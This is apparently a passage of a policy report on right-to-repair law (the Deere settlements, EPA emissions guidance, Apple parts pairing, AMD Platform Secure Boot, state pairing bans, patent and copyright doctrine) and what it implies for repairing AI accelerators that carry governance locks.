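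The main tool is PRO Service, which Deere launched on 31 July 2025, while the case was still under way, according to John Deere's *Self-Repair Made Easy*. AgWeb's *Right To Repair Granted?* gives its price as $195 per tractor. Musharbash and colleagues found that the kit connecting the software to a machine cost another $1,100 and was out of stock in June 2026. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a WIRED report that the service had about a thousand daily users after a year and that Deere was struggling to make customers aware of it. The daily figure doesn't measure how many farmers use the tool a few times a year, which is how often most would need it, but it does suggest that access alone may not move much work away from dealers.

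Under a separate rule for new tools, Deere must share any tool that is necessary for repairs, or that does much the same job as an existing one, once more than half of its American dealer locations have it. Ferguson defends this threshold by arguing that a tool in so many dealerships is no longer an experiment. Musharbash and colleagues see a loophole in the same threshold in the farmers' settlement, because Deere could give different tools to different groups of dealers and keep each tool below it. A tool for a crop that grows in only a few states might stay below the threshold even if Deere weren't trying to avoid it.

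The FTC order partly answers this criticism. It specifies American dealerships, whereas the farmers' agreement did not say whether foreign ones counted. Deere must also tell the FTC within ten days if it gives any new repair tool to more than half of those dealerships without planning to offer owners an equivalent. Neither provision covers a tool that goes to half the dealerships or fewer, although Deere's dealers might object to a policy that kept useful tools from so many of them.

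The order lets owners install Deere's software but not change it. Deere keeps its intellectual property and can supply the tools by licence or subscription. Appendix A begins with a check on the user's credentials and on whether that user may see a particular machine's details. Deere may also require an independent repairer to have the owner's consent, which protects the owner.

### The $99 million class settlement

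To settle the farmers' own case, Deere agreed to pay $99 million into a fund for people who had bought repairs to its large farm machines from its dealers since January 2018, and to provide repair tools for ten years. In April 2026, Koenig (2026), in *'What're We Doing Here?' Judge Asks FTC After Deere Deal*, reported that Judge Johnston asked whether the FTC's case still had a purpose after this agreement. After the FTC reached its own settlement, Deere and the farmers agreed that the lists of repair resources in the two settlements would have the same meaning, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026).

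The settlement amount is more controversial. DTN's *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026) reports that the farmers' expert, the economist Russell Lamb, found that Deere had substantial market power and had harmed competition. He estimated the overcharges at $190.0 million to $387.3 million, so the fund would cover between about a quarter and a half of them. That is well above the 5% to 15% that such settlements typically recover, according to a report Tsai quotes.

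Wilson was one of the plaintiffs but now opposes the settlement. Musharbash and colleagues, who represent Wilson's farm, point out that a successful antitrust plaintiff receives three times the damages. They argue that the $99 million settlement should be compared with tripled damages of $570 million to $1.162 billion, of which it is only 8.5% to 17.4%. Lawyers' fees and expenses could take $51 million of the fund. If 200,000 farmers claimed, the average payment would be about $240, or about $395 with lower deductions. Lamb's estimate also seems to cover only repair labour, so it would leave out crop losses like Wilson's.

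The comparison with tripled damages is useful but somewhat unfair, because farmers would receive them only if they won. Ignoring legal costs and delay, a certain $99 million is worth as much as a 17% chance of winning $570 million, or a 9% chance of winning $1.162 billion. The farmers' case had survived an early attempt to end it, so their chances may well have been better than that. They also get the repair tools, which their lawyers value at $240 million to $648 million. According to the objection, the lawyers haven't explained how they reached those figures. Anyone judging the settlement needs that explanation, because the tools make up most of its claimed value. The omission of lost crops seems to me the stronger complaint, because farmers would give up those claims without payment.

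Johnston gave the settlement preliminary approval in August and saw "no obvious reasons to doubt its fairness". Objections are due by 4 December 2026, and a hearing on its fairness is scheduled for 19 January 2027.

### The emissions lock

Many modern diesel engines use selective catalytic reduction, which injects a fluid into the exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. If the fluid runs out or the system develops a fault, the engine's software cuts power in stages. Farmers call this "limp mode", and the FTC order calls the last stage a "final inducement". The machine may still be mechanically capable of full power, but the software withholds it until somebody repairs the fault and resets the engine.

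This lock is the part of a tractor most like a usage licence. It reduces what the machine can do when a condition set by public policy is not met, and it protects people other than the owner, such as neighbours who breathe the exhaust. A farmer therefore can't simply argue that the tractor is private property. The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, also forbids removing or disabling the emission controls.

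Some repairs require a mechanic to override the emissions controls temporarily, but the software that does this could also help someone run a polluting engine indefinitely. Manufacturers cited the legal ban on tampering with these controls as a reason to keep the tools within their dealer networks. Western Ag Network's *EPA Guidance Allows Farmers, Independent Shops to Repair Equipment Emissions* (2026) quotes the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as saying that manufacturers thought the law stopped them from helping third parties with repairs that involved temporarily disabling a control.

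Northern Ag Network reports that two supporters of the right to repair, Repair.org and the Public Interest Research Group, alleged in July 2022 that Deere might be breaking the Clean Air Act by *not* letting owners and independent repairers fix emissions systems. In January 2023, repair campaigner Willie Cade sued the EPA for failing to enforce the Act against the company.

The EPA issued guidance on 2 February 2026. Owners may temporarily override emissions controls to make a repair, provided that the repair returns the machine to compliance, as EPA's *ICYMI* (2026) explains. Manufacturers can therefore no longer use the Clean Air Act to justify withholding repair tools. The agency didn't weaken any emissions standard or change the law, which already contained a written exception for repairs. Farm Equipment's *EPA Issues Guidance on Self Repair of Nonroad Engines* reports an equipment dealers'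 association's initial reading that the guidance changed neither the law nor current practice.

The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, accused manufacturers of making false claims about the Act. That may be too harsh on Deere, which had itself asked the agency to confirm that temporary overrides were lawful, according to Farm Policy News' *EPA Affirms Farmers' Right to Repair Equipment*. Deere could face penalties for assisting tampering, so it had some reason to be cautious. It also had a commercial reason, because the cautious reading sent customers to its dealers. A public lock can give a company both motives, and they are hard to tell apart from outside.

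Permission to repair also did not give farmers the means to do it. The February guidance removed one reason for refusing to share the tools, but the FTC order is what specifically obliges Deere to provide emissions resets. The law on road vehicles has long been more direct. EPA's *Freedom to Fix* lists what car and truck manufacturers must supply to independent repairers, including diagnostic data, reprogramming information and the manufacturers' own tools. In July 2026, EPA (2026) repeated that manufacturers must provide the same service and repair information that they give their own service centres. Pollution law can evidently both restrict tampering and require access to repair.

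### What carries over to chips

The emissions dispute gives chip owners reason for concern, because a manufacturer can interpret a legal restriction more broadly than the public needs and may profit from doing so. If a law forbade tampering with a chip's location software, for instance, Nvidia or a server maker might refuse to give independent repairers any tool that touched the firmware, even to fix an unrelated fault. Lawmakers could prevent this by including a repair exception and a duty to supply tools in the law from the start. The Chip Security Act currently works against independent repair in one respect, since a company that chooses the declaration method must certify continuous control over the chips' repair.

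The EPA's condition would be harder to apply to chips. It works for tractors because running one without emissions controls for an afternoon adds only a little pollution, and the owner can then restore the controls. Unlocking one accelerator on a workbench would also pose little danger. But if the owner of 10,000 accelerators could unlock all of them for a month by claiming to do maintenance, a forbidden training run might be over before anyone restored the locks. A promise to restore the lock on a smuggled chip would be worth almost nothing, because American officials couldn't inspect the chip. A repair exception for chips would probably need to limit how many an owner could unlock at once and for how long.

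Opening Deere's lock mostly meant selling licences to more people, because its dealers already had the full software. In the chip designs that Petrie describes, by contrast, only the authoriser holds the private key, and sharing it would defeat the lock on every chip at once. Owners would instead need a way to get individual repairs approved.

The monopoly theory applies only partly to AI chips. An update that added a lock to chips already sold would resemble the first route under *Kodak*, a change of policy after purchase, and chip buyers also have difficulty foreseeing lifetime costs. But a plaintiff would still have to show that the manufacturer was keeping competitors out of a market such as repair. A manufacturer would have a much better defence than Deere had if it did only what a statute required, but its position would be closer to Deere's if it used the statute as a pretext to reserve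 repairs for itself.

Applying the terms of the Deere order to AI accelerators would leave a governance lock in place. The order defines necessary tools as those a machine needs to work fully "in accordance with factory specifications". A locked accelerator's factory specifications would include the lock, so an independent repairer could replace a failed component and restart the licence counter, but would have no right to remove the counter or increase its allowance. The farmers' settlement is more explicit. RFD-TV's *Deere Settlement Gives Farmers Repair Claim Deadline Window* reports that it limits changes to core software and factory performance settings.

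The clause on disabling electronic locks looks more promising for owners, because it covers "any" lock that hinders a repair. But the order does not require Deere to do anything inconsistent with federal, state or local law, regulations or even guidance. The emissions reset is therefore easiest to defend while the EPA still says it is lawful, although the exception in the Clean Air Act would remain if the agency changed its position. For chips, a Commerce Department rule against disabling location verification would override an equivalent clause, and informal guidance from the department might do the same.

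## Parts pairing in phones and servers, and what it would mean for repairing accelerators

Jared Wilson's combine would not accept a new valve until someone with Deere's software reprogrammed a control unit. Apple's iPhones have a similar check, called parts pairing. Software ties a component to one device, and a replacement works fully only after the maker approves it. Perzanowski (2023), in *Testimony and Statement of Aaron Perzanowski*, told a House subcommittee that such software undoes the idea of interchangeable parts, which had made repair easier and more reliable. Microsoft and Sony, for example, pair the disc drive in their game consoles to the main circuit board, so an owner can't replace a broken drive with an identical one.

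AI servers rely on interchangeable parts too. A typical one holds eight identical accelerator modules, and a technician can replace a faulty one. A government tracking chips might want to tie each module to its server, because a smuggler could otherwise leave the server in an approved building and ship the modules elsewhere.

### How an iPhone checks a new part

Apple's *iPhone Parts and Service History* and Apple's *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair* describe most of the process:

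1. During manufacture, Apple calibrates each part and stores the data on its own servers.
2. After a repair, the phone detects a part whose identifier doesn't match its records.
3. The owner or repairer starts a program called Repair Assistant from the phone's settings. It retrieves the part's calibration data, which requires Wi-Fi, the latest operating system and a battery more than 20% full.
4. If this works, the phone lists the part as "Genuine", or as "Used" if it came from another iPhone. If the phone can't verify the part, it lists it as "Unknown", which may reduce what the phone is worth in a trade-in.

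The consequences of an unfinished repair depend on the part. Face and fingerprint unlocking (Face ID and Touch ID) stay off until their parts are calibrated. On most models, other parts keep working, though perhaps less well. On the iPhone 18 Pro, however, the camera doesn't work until someone finishes the repair or restores the phone. For the previous model, Apple's *iPhone 17 Pro Camera* only recommends running Repair Assistant after replacing the camera.

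Older iPhones could lose more functions after a part was replaced. *Oregon Just Struck a Blow to Parts Pairing and Won a Decade*, by iFixit, which sells parts and publishes repair guides, lists front cameras that might not work at all and screens that lost automatic brightness. Some phones displayed an "unidentified battery" warning even when the battery was an Apple original from another phone of the same model.

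A replacement part that works at first may also stop working later. According to Perzanowski, thousands of iPhones failed to start in 2016 after an Apple update detected a replacement connector between the home button and the fingerprint sensor. Some had worked normally for months after the repair. Apple restored the phones after a public backlash and a class action. An accelerator's owner would face the same risk if the maker could add a pairing check in a firmware update that the owner couldn't undo.

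### Apple's reasons

Apple's best argument for parts pairing is that a counterfeit fingerprint or face sensor might let an attacker into a phone that holds its owner's bank cards and messages. Apple's *Longevity, by Design* (2024) cites researchers who used external hardware to bypass the fingerprint sensors of three popular PCs in 2023. The example shows that attacks through a sensor are practical, although it did not involve iPhones.

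Calibration is also a real need. An iPhone adjusts its screen to the surrounding light, and each screen has to be matched to its light sensor because of small manufacturing differences. Apple keeps the calibration data on its servers partly so that it survives if a memory chip on the part fails. This explains why a new screen needs some data from Apple, but not why a phone should refuse a part that lacks it, and Apple has largely stopped defending such refusals for screens. MacRumors' *iPhone 12 Camera Repairs Require Apple's Proprietary System Configuration Tool* (2020) reports iFixit's objection that a camera is not a security component, which is also a fair objection to the iPhone 18 Pro's rule.

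The third reason is theft. Activation Lock stops a thief from reactivating a stolen iPhone. In 2024 Apple extended it to individual parts, so a phone restricts calibration for a part taken from a locked or lost device. This makes stolen phones less valuable for spares, along with locked phones that nobody stole. John Bumstead, who refurbishes MacBooks, told iFixit that every part in such a device "has been condemned to death".

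Apple denies that pairing is meant to drive customers to its own repair service, and points out that it performs fewer than a third of out-of-warranty repairs. That weakens the charge of monopoly, though Apple can still profit from selling parts to the people who do the rest. An FTC report found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' broader claims about the dangers of independent repair, according to Communications of the ACM's *Fighting for the Right to Repair*. The biometric argument is less vulnerable to this criticism than the others because it covers only a few parts, which have an obvious security function.

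### What Apple conceded

Apple has loosened pairing considerably since 2022, when it began selling parts and tools to the public. In 2023 it let repairers complete calibration without contacting the company. Apple (2024) announced in April that recent iPhones would accept used Apple parts with full calibration, and that customers would no longer have to give a device's serial number when ordering most parts. Two months later Apple promised to show health readings for third-party batteries and to let owners turn on True Tone with third-party screens. True Tone adjusts the screen's colours to the surrounding light. Apple (2025) extended the parts programme to iPads.

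iFixit's *Apple Finally Promises to Enable Third Party Parts Mostly* reads the 2024 changes as preparation for new laws in Oregon and Colorado. Apple had certainly resisted those laws. According to Reinhart's *Oregon Passes Right to Repair Law*, a law firm's summary, the company lobbied against the Oregon bill and defended pairing in public testimony, while Google endorsed the bill. Apple's own account is that its engineers had already worked on reusing parts for two years. Both accounts may be true, since engineers could have started the work for other reasons and the laws could have settled when Apple released it.

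Apple kept its check on biometric sensors while loosening its restrictions on replacement screens and batteries. This suggests that an accelerator manufacturer could also protect the component that matters for security without controlling every repair.

### The Oregon and Colorado bans

Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1596* (2024) and Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) define parts pairing in the same words, as a manufacturer's practice of "using software to identify component parts through a unique identifier". Neither law bans the practice outright. They forbid a manufacturer to use it to:

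- prevent or hinder an owner or independent repairer from installing or enabling a working replacement part, including one the manufacturer hasn't approved;
- reduce the device's functionality or performance;
- make the device display misleading warnings about unidentified parts.

Oregon's rule on warnings covers only those the owner can't immediately dismiss. Colorado's covers misleading warnings in general, and singles out the ones the owner can't immediately dismiss as particularly objectionable. Oregon's ban applies to devices first made and sold after 1 January 2025, and Colorado's to those first made and sold or used there after 1 January 2026.

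The exceptions differ more. Oregon lets a manufacturer use pairing to limit a battery after a "thermal event", such as overheating. Colorado lets devices record and display their repair history, and it allows pairing for standalone biometric components, but not for sensors bundled into commonly replaced parts, such as a fingerprint sensor built into the screen. Without that limit, a manufacturer could put a sensor in every screen and pair the whole assembly.

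It is unclear whether the wording covers the iPhone 18 Pro's camera rule. Apple could argue that the rule doesn't prevent a repair, since anyone with a suitable part can finish the job in the settings menu. A repairer could answer that the phone disables a working camera until Apple's software approves it, which at least hinders the repair. The repairer's case would be stronger if the camera came from another manufacturer and Repair Assistant could not complete the job.

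These laws do less for accelerators than for phones. Oregon's covers only products in general household use. Colorado's has no such limit, and in April 2026 a state House committee voted 7–4 to shelve a bill that would have exempted information technology used in critical infrastructure (Colorado General Assembly, *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair*, 2026). But Colorado requires manufacturers to provide a way to reset security locks only for farm equipment and powered wheelchairs, and expressly excludes digital electronics from that requirement. Its law also does not permit anyone to alter a device in a way that breaks federal law. An owner could therefore use the ban to challenge a pairing check that Nvidia had chosen to add, but probably not one that the federal government required.

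### Platform Secure Boot

Data centres already contain a lock that resembles parts pairing. Platform Secure Boot, a feature of AMD's server processors, can permanently tie a processor to one server maker's circuit boards. These chips are central processors rather than AI accelerators, but the same technique could work on either.

In 2018 the reviewers at ServeTheHome, a website about servers, found that an AMD processor they had tried in a Dell machine would no longer work in their other test systems. ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* explains that AMD ships its processors unlocked. When a processor first starts in a board with Platform Secure Boot (PSB) enabled, the board blows fuses in the processor to record the key the server maker signs its firmware with. From then on, the processor works only in boards whose firmware is signed with that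 key. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* reports that Lenovo uses PSB too.

The lock protects against malware hidden in the firmware that starts the computer. This malware is dangerous because it runs before the operating system and can survive reinstalling all the other software. AMD describes the lock as a strong defence against remote attackers, and a bank or cloud company might well want it.

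The lock restricts repairers less than Apple's check in one respect, because they need no permission to move the processor from a failed Dell board to another Dell board that uses the same key. But a laboratory that salvages the processor from a scrapped Dell server can't use it in another maker's board at all. Apple can approve a used screen with a download, whereas nobody can restore a blown fuse. The security company IOActive (2024) found that the fuses include a field for revoking old signing keys and another that makes the settings permanent.

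The server maker HPE protects its firmware without locking the processor. HPE told ServeTheHome that it fuses its key into a management chip on its own board, and that this chip checks the firmware. HPE had at first told the site that it used AMD's feature, so even a server maker's representatives can be confused about what it locks. Dell's method may offer extra protection if an attacker swaps the whole board, since the processor would reject firmware with the wrong signature. HPE's method offers similar protection against the remote attackers AMD mentions, and it leaves the processor reusable. Server makers could therefore choose between the two methods, and some chose the one that limits where a customer can use the processor.

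Platform Secure Boot may fall outside state bans that define parts pairing by a "unique identifier", because it checks a server maker's signature on firmware rather than an individual component's serial number. A chipmaker that wanted to restrict replacement accelerators could bind them to a brand of server and argue that it wasn't pairing parts.

### What fails in an accelerator and who repairs it

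The easiest parts to replace are outside the accelerator, such as fans, pumps and power supplies. The whole module is the next easiest, since a technician can swap it in a data centre. Repairing the module's circuit board is specialist work that requires soldering equipment and good diagnosis. Memory is harder still, because an H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor, rather than in separate chips on the board as in a gaming card. Replacing the whole package or module is therefore often the only realistic remedy.

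Owners rarely attempt the harder repairs while the warranty lasts. Industry sources told Reuters that Nvidia's warranty normally runs for three years and that the company usually replaces a defective GPU (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Independent repair therefore matters most to people who keep chips after the warranty ends or buy them used. They tend to be smaller buyers with less money for replacements.

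Failure rates are easy to overstate. Meta's often-quoted 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes a training job on about 16,000 H100s that stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Problems with GPUs and their memory caused nearly three-fifths of the stops. But one malfunctioning chip can stop the whole job, and a restart may be enough to fix the problem. If Meta had replaced a chip after every GPU-related stop, it would have replaced about 10% of its chips a year, and the true figure was probably lower.

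Evidence from the Chinese repair trade suggests a higher failure rate for older chips. Reuters' sources estimated that an Nvidia GPU lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance, or that roughly 20% to 50% of chips need repair each year. Some of these sources made their living from repairs, and the chips they described had sometimes run around the clock for years without the manufacturer's support. A lawful owner with good cooling and regular maintenance should expect fewer failures.

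### Where a lock would stop the repair

Suppose a university laboratory owns a server with eight accelerators. The warranty has ended, one module fails, and the laboratory hires an independent repairer who has bought a used module of the same model. The locks could interrupt the job at several points:

1. **Diagnosis.** The repairer runs tests to find the faulty module. Signed firmware doesn't prevent this, but the maker could restrict its best diagnostic software to authorised partners, as Deere did.
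2. **Opening the module.** A blown power component on the module's board might be cheap to replace. If a tamper-responding enclosure covers the board, however, the repairer has to abandon the cheap repair and replace the whole module.
3. **Fitting the replacement.** With pairing, the server compares the new module's identity with an approved list and rejects it. With a lock like AMD's, the module fails to start if it came from another maker's server, and no later approval can help.
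4. **Restarting work.** Under a usage licence, the replacement needs a licence of its own, and the laboratory loses the old chip's remaining allowance.
5. **Returning the server to use.** If the laboratory rents out spare capacity, a chip that lost its keys during a repair can't give the attestation that some customers require.

Re-approval would be fairly simple for pairing. The repairer would submit the identities of both modules and evidence that the laboratory owned the new one. The issuer would check that nobody had reported it stolen or smuggled, and then sign a new list for the server. Apple's Repair Assistant shows that most of this could happen automatically. A server without internet access would need another route, such as a signed file on a memory stick.

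Tamper response is much harder to reverse. The enclosure has erased the key that the chip would use to prove its identity, so the issuer can't tell remotely whether the repairer replaced a capacitor or installed a device to defeat the lock. Somebody trusted would have to inspect the module, give it new keys and seal it again. An independent repairer could do this only if the maker or regulator certified its workshop, which would make it an authorised repairer. If the design had also blown the chip's fuses, the chip would be permanently disabled and no approval could restore it.

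The delay would matter more than the paperwork. At failure rates between 10% and 50% a year, the laboratory's eight chips would need about one to four repairs a year. If each approval took three days and the whole server stood idle meanwhile, the laboratory would lose about two to twelve days of work a year. A cloud company could avoid most of this delay by stocking modules that the issuer had already approved for its servers, but a laboratory with one server would have to buy an expensive spare and keep it unused until it was needed.

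Pairing would also make salvage harder. A repairer can often build one working server from two broken ones, provided the good modules can be moved between them. If the issuer that must authorize the swap has closed or no longer supports an old model, the repairer could be unable to use modules that still work.

### Repair of banned chips in China

The best argument for restricting accelerator repair is that companies in China have repaired chips that US export controls were meant to keep out. In a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg in July 2025, two repair firms said that around a dozen small companies in Shenzhen and elsewhere in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, mostly H100s. The United States had banned sales of the H100 to China before the chip launched. Repairing it is legal under Chinese law, but Nvidia can't lawfully help.

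One firm had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it began working on AI chips in late 2024. It soon formed a separate company that could handle up to 500 chips a month, with a test room large enough for 256 servers. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each repair. Another firm handled up to 200 chips a month and charged about a tenth of each chip's original price. Their work included replacing fans and broken parts, repairing circuit boards, and fixing memory faults.

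The Reuters report contains evidence against an Nvidia spokesperson's statement to the agency that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". A server with eight H20s, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for lawful sale in China, was likely to cost more than a million yuan, or at least 125,000 yuan per chip including its share of the server. Even the more expensive repair at the first firm cost less than a sixth of that per-chip price, and it saved a chip better suited than the H20 to training AI models.

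Repair can extend the life of smuggled chips, but it is uncertain how many are repaired. Together the two firms could repair 8,400 chips a year, less than 2% of the estimated 450,000 smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If all dozen companies matched the larger firm, they could repair about 72,000 a year, which would be a significant contribution. However, some of those chips would be legal. The firms also repaired A100s, and Chinese buyers could have lawfully imported many of these during the more than two years they were on the market before the ban.

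It doesn't follow that American or European owners should have fewer rights to repair. The Chinese firms work without official support from Nvidia, so refusing manuals and diagnostic software to a repairer in Ohio would not deprive those firms of anything Nvidia now gives them. If Nvidia shared these materials widely, the firms might eventually get leaked copies. But they already repair profitably without them, so a leak would probably only make their work faster and cheaper.

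A pairing check would hurt them more, because a smuggled server would need approval from an issuer that could refuse it. This is the strongest case for pairing accelerators, and Apple's treatment of parts from stolen phones is a precedent. But the benefit comes from refusing chips identified as smuggled, so the issuer could automatically approve every other repair, including those by independent repairers, and lose little of that benefit. It would still need a way to correct mistakes, since a used module might pass through several honest owners before anyone discovered it had once gone missing.

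Restrictions on repair would also work slowly. If a chip runs for two to five years before it fails, a smuggler's customer could train several generations of AI models on it before needing a repair. Chinese traders told Reuters that demand was already moving to Nvidia's newer B200. Stopping a chip at the border prevents all use of it, whereas blocking its repair prevents only use after the first serious fault.

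Security is a separate reason to control repairs, since a malicious repairer could tamper with a server that holds valuable models. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was the leading supporter of the failed Colorado exemption, according to iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole in the Nation's Strongest*. iFixit replied that a maker should identify any device that needs a safeguard and explain the danger. That demand is reasonable for accelerators too. A maker could justify controlling who replaces the component that stores a chip's keys, but would struggle to justify the same control over a fan.

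Spare modules are the hardest case, because a replacement module is itself a working accelerator. If Nvidia had to sell modules to anyone who claimed to be a repairer, smugglers would make the same claim. The exchange system used by car-parts dealers offers a partial answer. Their customers get a replacement at the normal price only after handing in the broken part. A chipmaker could require the failed module back, check its identity and supply one replacement for it. Independent repairers could work under that rule without increasing the number of accelerators in circulation.

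## What property, copyright and repair law gives the buyer of an accelerator

Current law doesn't require a scheme for exchanging failed modules, so creating one would probably need new legislation. Existing law protects accelerator owners fairly well from lawsuits over how they use or repair a chip. It helps them much less when a chip won't run, because legal permission to unlock the chip is of little use without the key.

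### Patent rights end at the sale

Courts have long disliked restrictions that continue to bind goods after a sale. Perzanowski explains that in fifteenth-century English law, someone who sold a horse kept no legal interest in it. The jurist Edward Coke later called limits on resale or use void because they were "against Trade and Traffique", a passage quoted in Schwabe's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc*. There were also practical objections. A later buyer may not know about a restriction, checking every object for hidden terms is expensive, and a restriction can prevent the most valuable use of a scarce machine. The same objections apply to a second-hand accelerator.

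Under the patent law doctrine of exhaustion, a patent holder's control over an item ends with its sale. The leading case is *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), which Mann, in *Federal Circuit loses again*, called a landmark. Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and not resell them, and it fitted the cartridges with a microchip to prevent refilling. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, defeated the microchip, and sold them refilled. Lexmark sued one of these companies, Impression Products, for patent infringement and lost. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2017), the Supreme Court held that Lexmark exhausted its patent rights when it sold the cartridges, though its restrictions might still be enforceable as contract terms.

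Nvidia therefore could not use its patents to stop a university from running a particular computation on the university's chips, or to stop a repairer from fixing them. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that replacing the worn fabric of a patented convertible roof was lawful repair. Replacing a blown power component on an accelerator board looks much the same. Building what amounts to a new module from salvaged pieces would be riskier, because patent law distinguishes repair from making the patented article again.

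But the Court did not order Lexmark to remove its microchips, and refillers still had to defeat them. Exhaustion is a defence against a lawsuit and doesn't oblige anyone to build a product that the buyer can open. A lock that depends on the maker's private key still works after the patent rights have ended.

A maker can also avoid exhaustion by not selling. Google has long rented out its own AI chips through its cloud service. Patent holders can restrict the manufacturers they license, too. In the Court's example, quoted in the *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin*, a computer developer licenses a manufacturer to sell its machines only for non-commercial use. If the manufacturer sells one for commercial use, the developer can sue it for infringement.

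### The firmware comes with a licence

Copyright has its own version of exhaustion, the first sale doctrine, which lets the owner of a lawful copy resell it. Software companies usually avoid the doctrine by licensing copies of their programs instead of selling them. The buyer of an accelerator may own the chip outright but have only a licence to use its firmware and drivers. At the end of 2017, for instance, Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce gaming drivers to forbid their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Nvidia could not have used patent law to impose that condition on the cards it sold.

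American courts disagree about when a licence is really a sale. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asked whether the agreement was labelled a licence and significantly restricted transfer and use. The Second Circuit in New York had given more weight in 2005 to whether the customer had paid for the copy and could keep it indefinitely. The difference matters because Section 117 of the copyright statute lets the owner of a copy adapt a program when that is essential to using it on a machine. A laboratory that owned its copy of the firmware might have a good copyright defence for correcting a fault in it, although the chip would still reject the corrected version.

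Repairers have firmer protection. In 1993 the computer maker MAI Systems won a case against Peak, an independent repair firm, by arguing that switching on a customer's computer made an unlawful copy of MAI's software in its memory. Congress responded with Section 117(c), which allows such copies during maintenance or repair. It protects the owner or lessee of the machine, regardless of who owns the software. An independent repairer can therefore start and test a broken AI server without infringing copyright, but the section doesn't authorise changes to the firmware.

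### Section 1201 and its repair exemptions

Anti-circumvention law is a separate obstacle. Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998 to reassure film studios, record labels and publishers that feared online copying. It forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including firmware. It also forbids making or distributing tools to do this. A repair firm that wilfully broke these rules for profit could face criminal charges.

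Section 1201 may not protect every governance lock. Lexmark sued a maker of replacement microchips under Section 1201 and lost in 2004. The appeals court reasoned that Lexmark's check stopped people from using the printer's program but not from reading it, since anyone who bought a printer could copy the code from its memory. An accelerator's owner could argue that a usage licence likewise blocks arithmetic rather than access to a copyrighted work. This argument would be weaker if the maker had encrypted the firmware and the owner had to decrypt it to remove the lock.

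The closest precedent for a data centre is a 2005 case that Perzanowski describes. StorageTek sold large tape storage systems and locked their error codes behind a password system called GetKey. Custom Hardware Engineering, a competing repair firm, needed those codes. It first used a device that tried many passwords, and later imitated the signals that made the machine release its codes. The Federal Circuit found that this probably did not violate Section 1201, because Section 117(c) allowed the copies the firm made, so breaking the lock led to no copyright infringement.

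An accelerator repairer could rely on the same reasoning in some courts, but the Ninth Circuit rejected it in 2010 and treats breaking the lock as unlawful even if no infringement follows. The circuit includes California, where Nvidia is based, so a careful repairer would want an explicit exemption.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from Section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. According to the Federal Register (2024), supporters of an exemption must show that the section will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. The first repair exemption, in 2015, covered motor vehicles. Later ones added home appliances, other consumer devices and medical equipment.

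None of these exemptions explicitly covers servers or AI accelerators. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists the general repair exemption as covering devices "designed primarily for use by consumers", which a data-centre GPU is not. Another exemption lets owners of routers and dedicated network devices run other software on them, but an accelerator is neither. The security research exemption does not authorise ordinary repair.

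In the 2024 round, iFixit and the advocacy group Public Knowledge asked the Copyright Office to close this gap with a broad exemption for commercial and industrial equipment, and listed business computing among their examples. The Register supported an exemption for retail food equipment, including the ice-cream machines at McDonald's, but declined the broader class, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. This left data-centre owners without a repair exemption.

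Even an exemption would have limited practical value, because the Librarian can suspend the ban on breaking locks but not the ban on distributing tools. In *US Copyright Office Says You Can Fix McDonald's Ice Cream Machines*, iFixit's Elizabeth Chamberlain points out that a restaurant owner may hack the machine but may not sell others a tool to do the same. Perzanowski calls the result a "hollow legal right" for people who can't write their own tools. This criticism applies especially to accelerators, because few laboratories could defeat an H100's security themselves, and the law would forbid those few from selling their method to the rest.

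The next round is under way, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical devices, which must go through the full process again (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters' first comments on the ten proposed classes are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. One proposed class concerns repair and has several subclasses, but it is unclear whether any would cover data-centre equipment. The deadline for petitions passed in August, so if none does, owners will probably have to wait for the 2030 round.

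The medical dispute shows what owners of accelerators would face if they asked for a repair exemption. Hospitals, like data centres, buy expensive machines and often depend on the maker to service them. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the trade group AdvaMed distinguished the software that runs a device from the software that services it. AdvaMed argued that manufacturers sell access to the servicing software separately and protect it with different locks. A chipmaker could say the same about its diagnostic programs. On 1 September, eight weeks before the notice, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the manufacturers and upheld the existing exemption, finding that using the software for repair was fair use, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*. That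 decision should help other repairers argue that their work is lawful, but it does not create an exemption for the equipment they repair.

### Which state repair laws cover servers

State repair laws go further than copyright exemptions because they require manufacturers to supply things. The Consumer Technology Association, a manufacturers' group, counted nine states with such laws in April 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Kansas, Minnesota, New York, Oregon, Texas and Washington. It told Colorado legislators that only their law included technology for critical infrastructure, such as data centres.

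The wording of the main statutes only partly supports this:

- Colorado covers digital electronic equipment in general, subject to listed exceptions, so it reaches servers and their accelerators.
- Minnesota also covers equipment that businesses buy, but exempts information technology intended for critical infrastructure.
- New York excludes products sold under business or government contracts rather than to consumers, which removes most data-centre equipment.
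- Oregon's and California's laws are built around household products.

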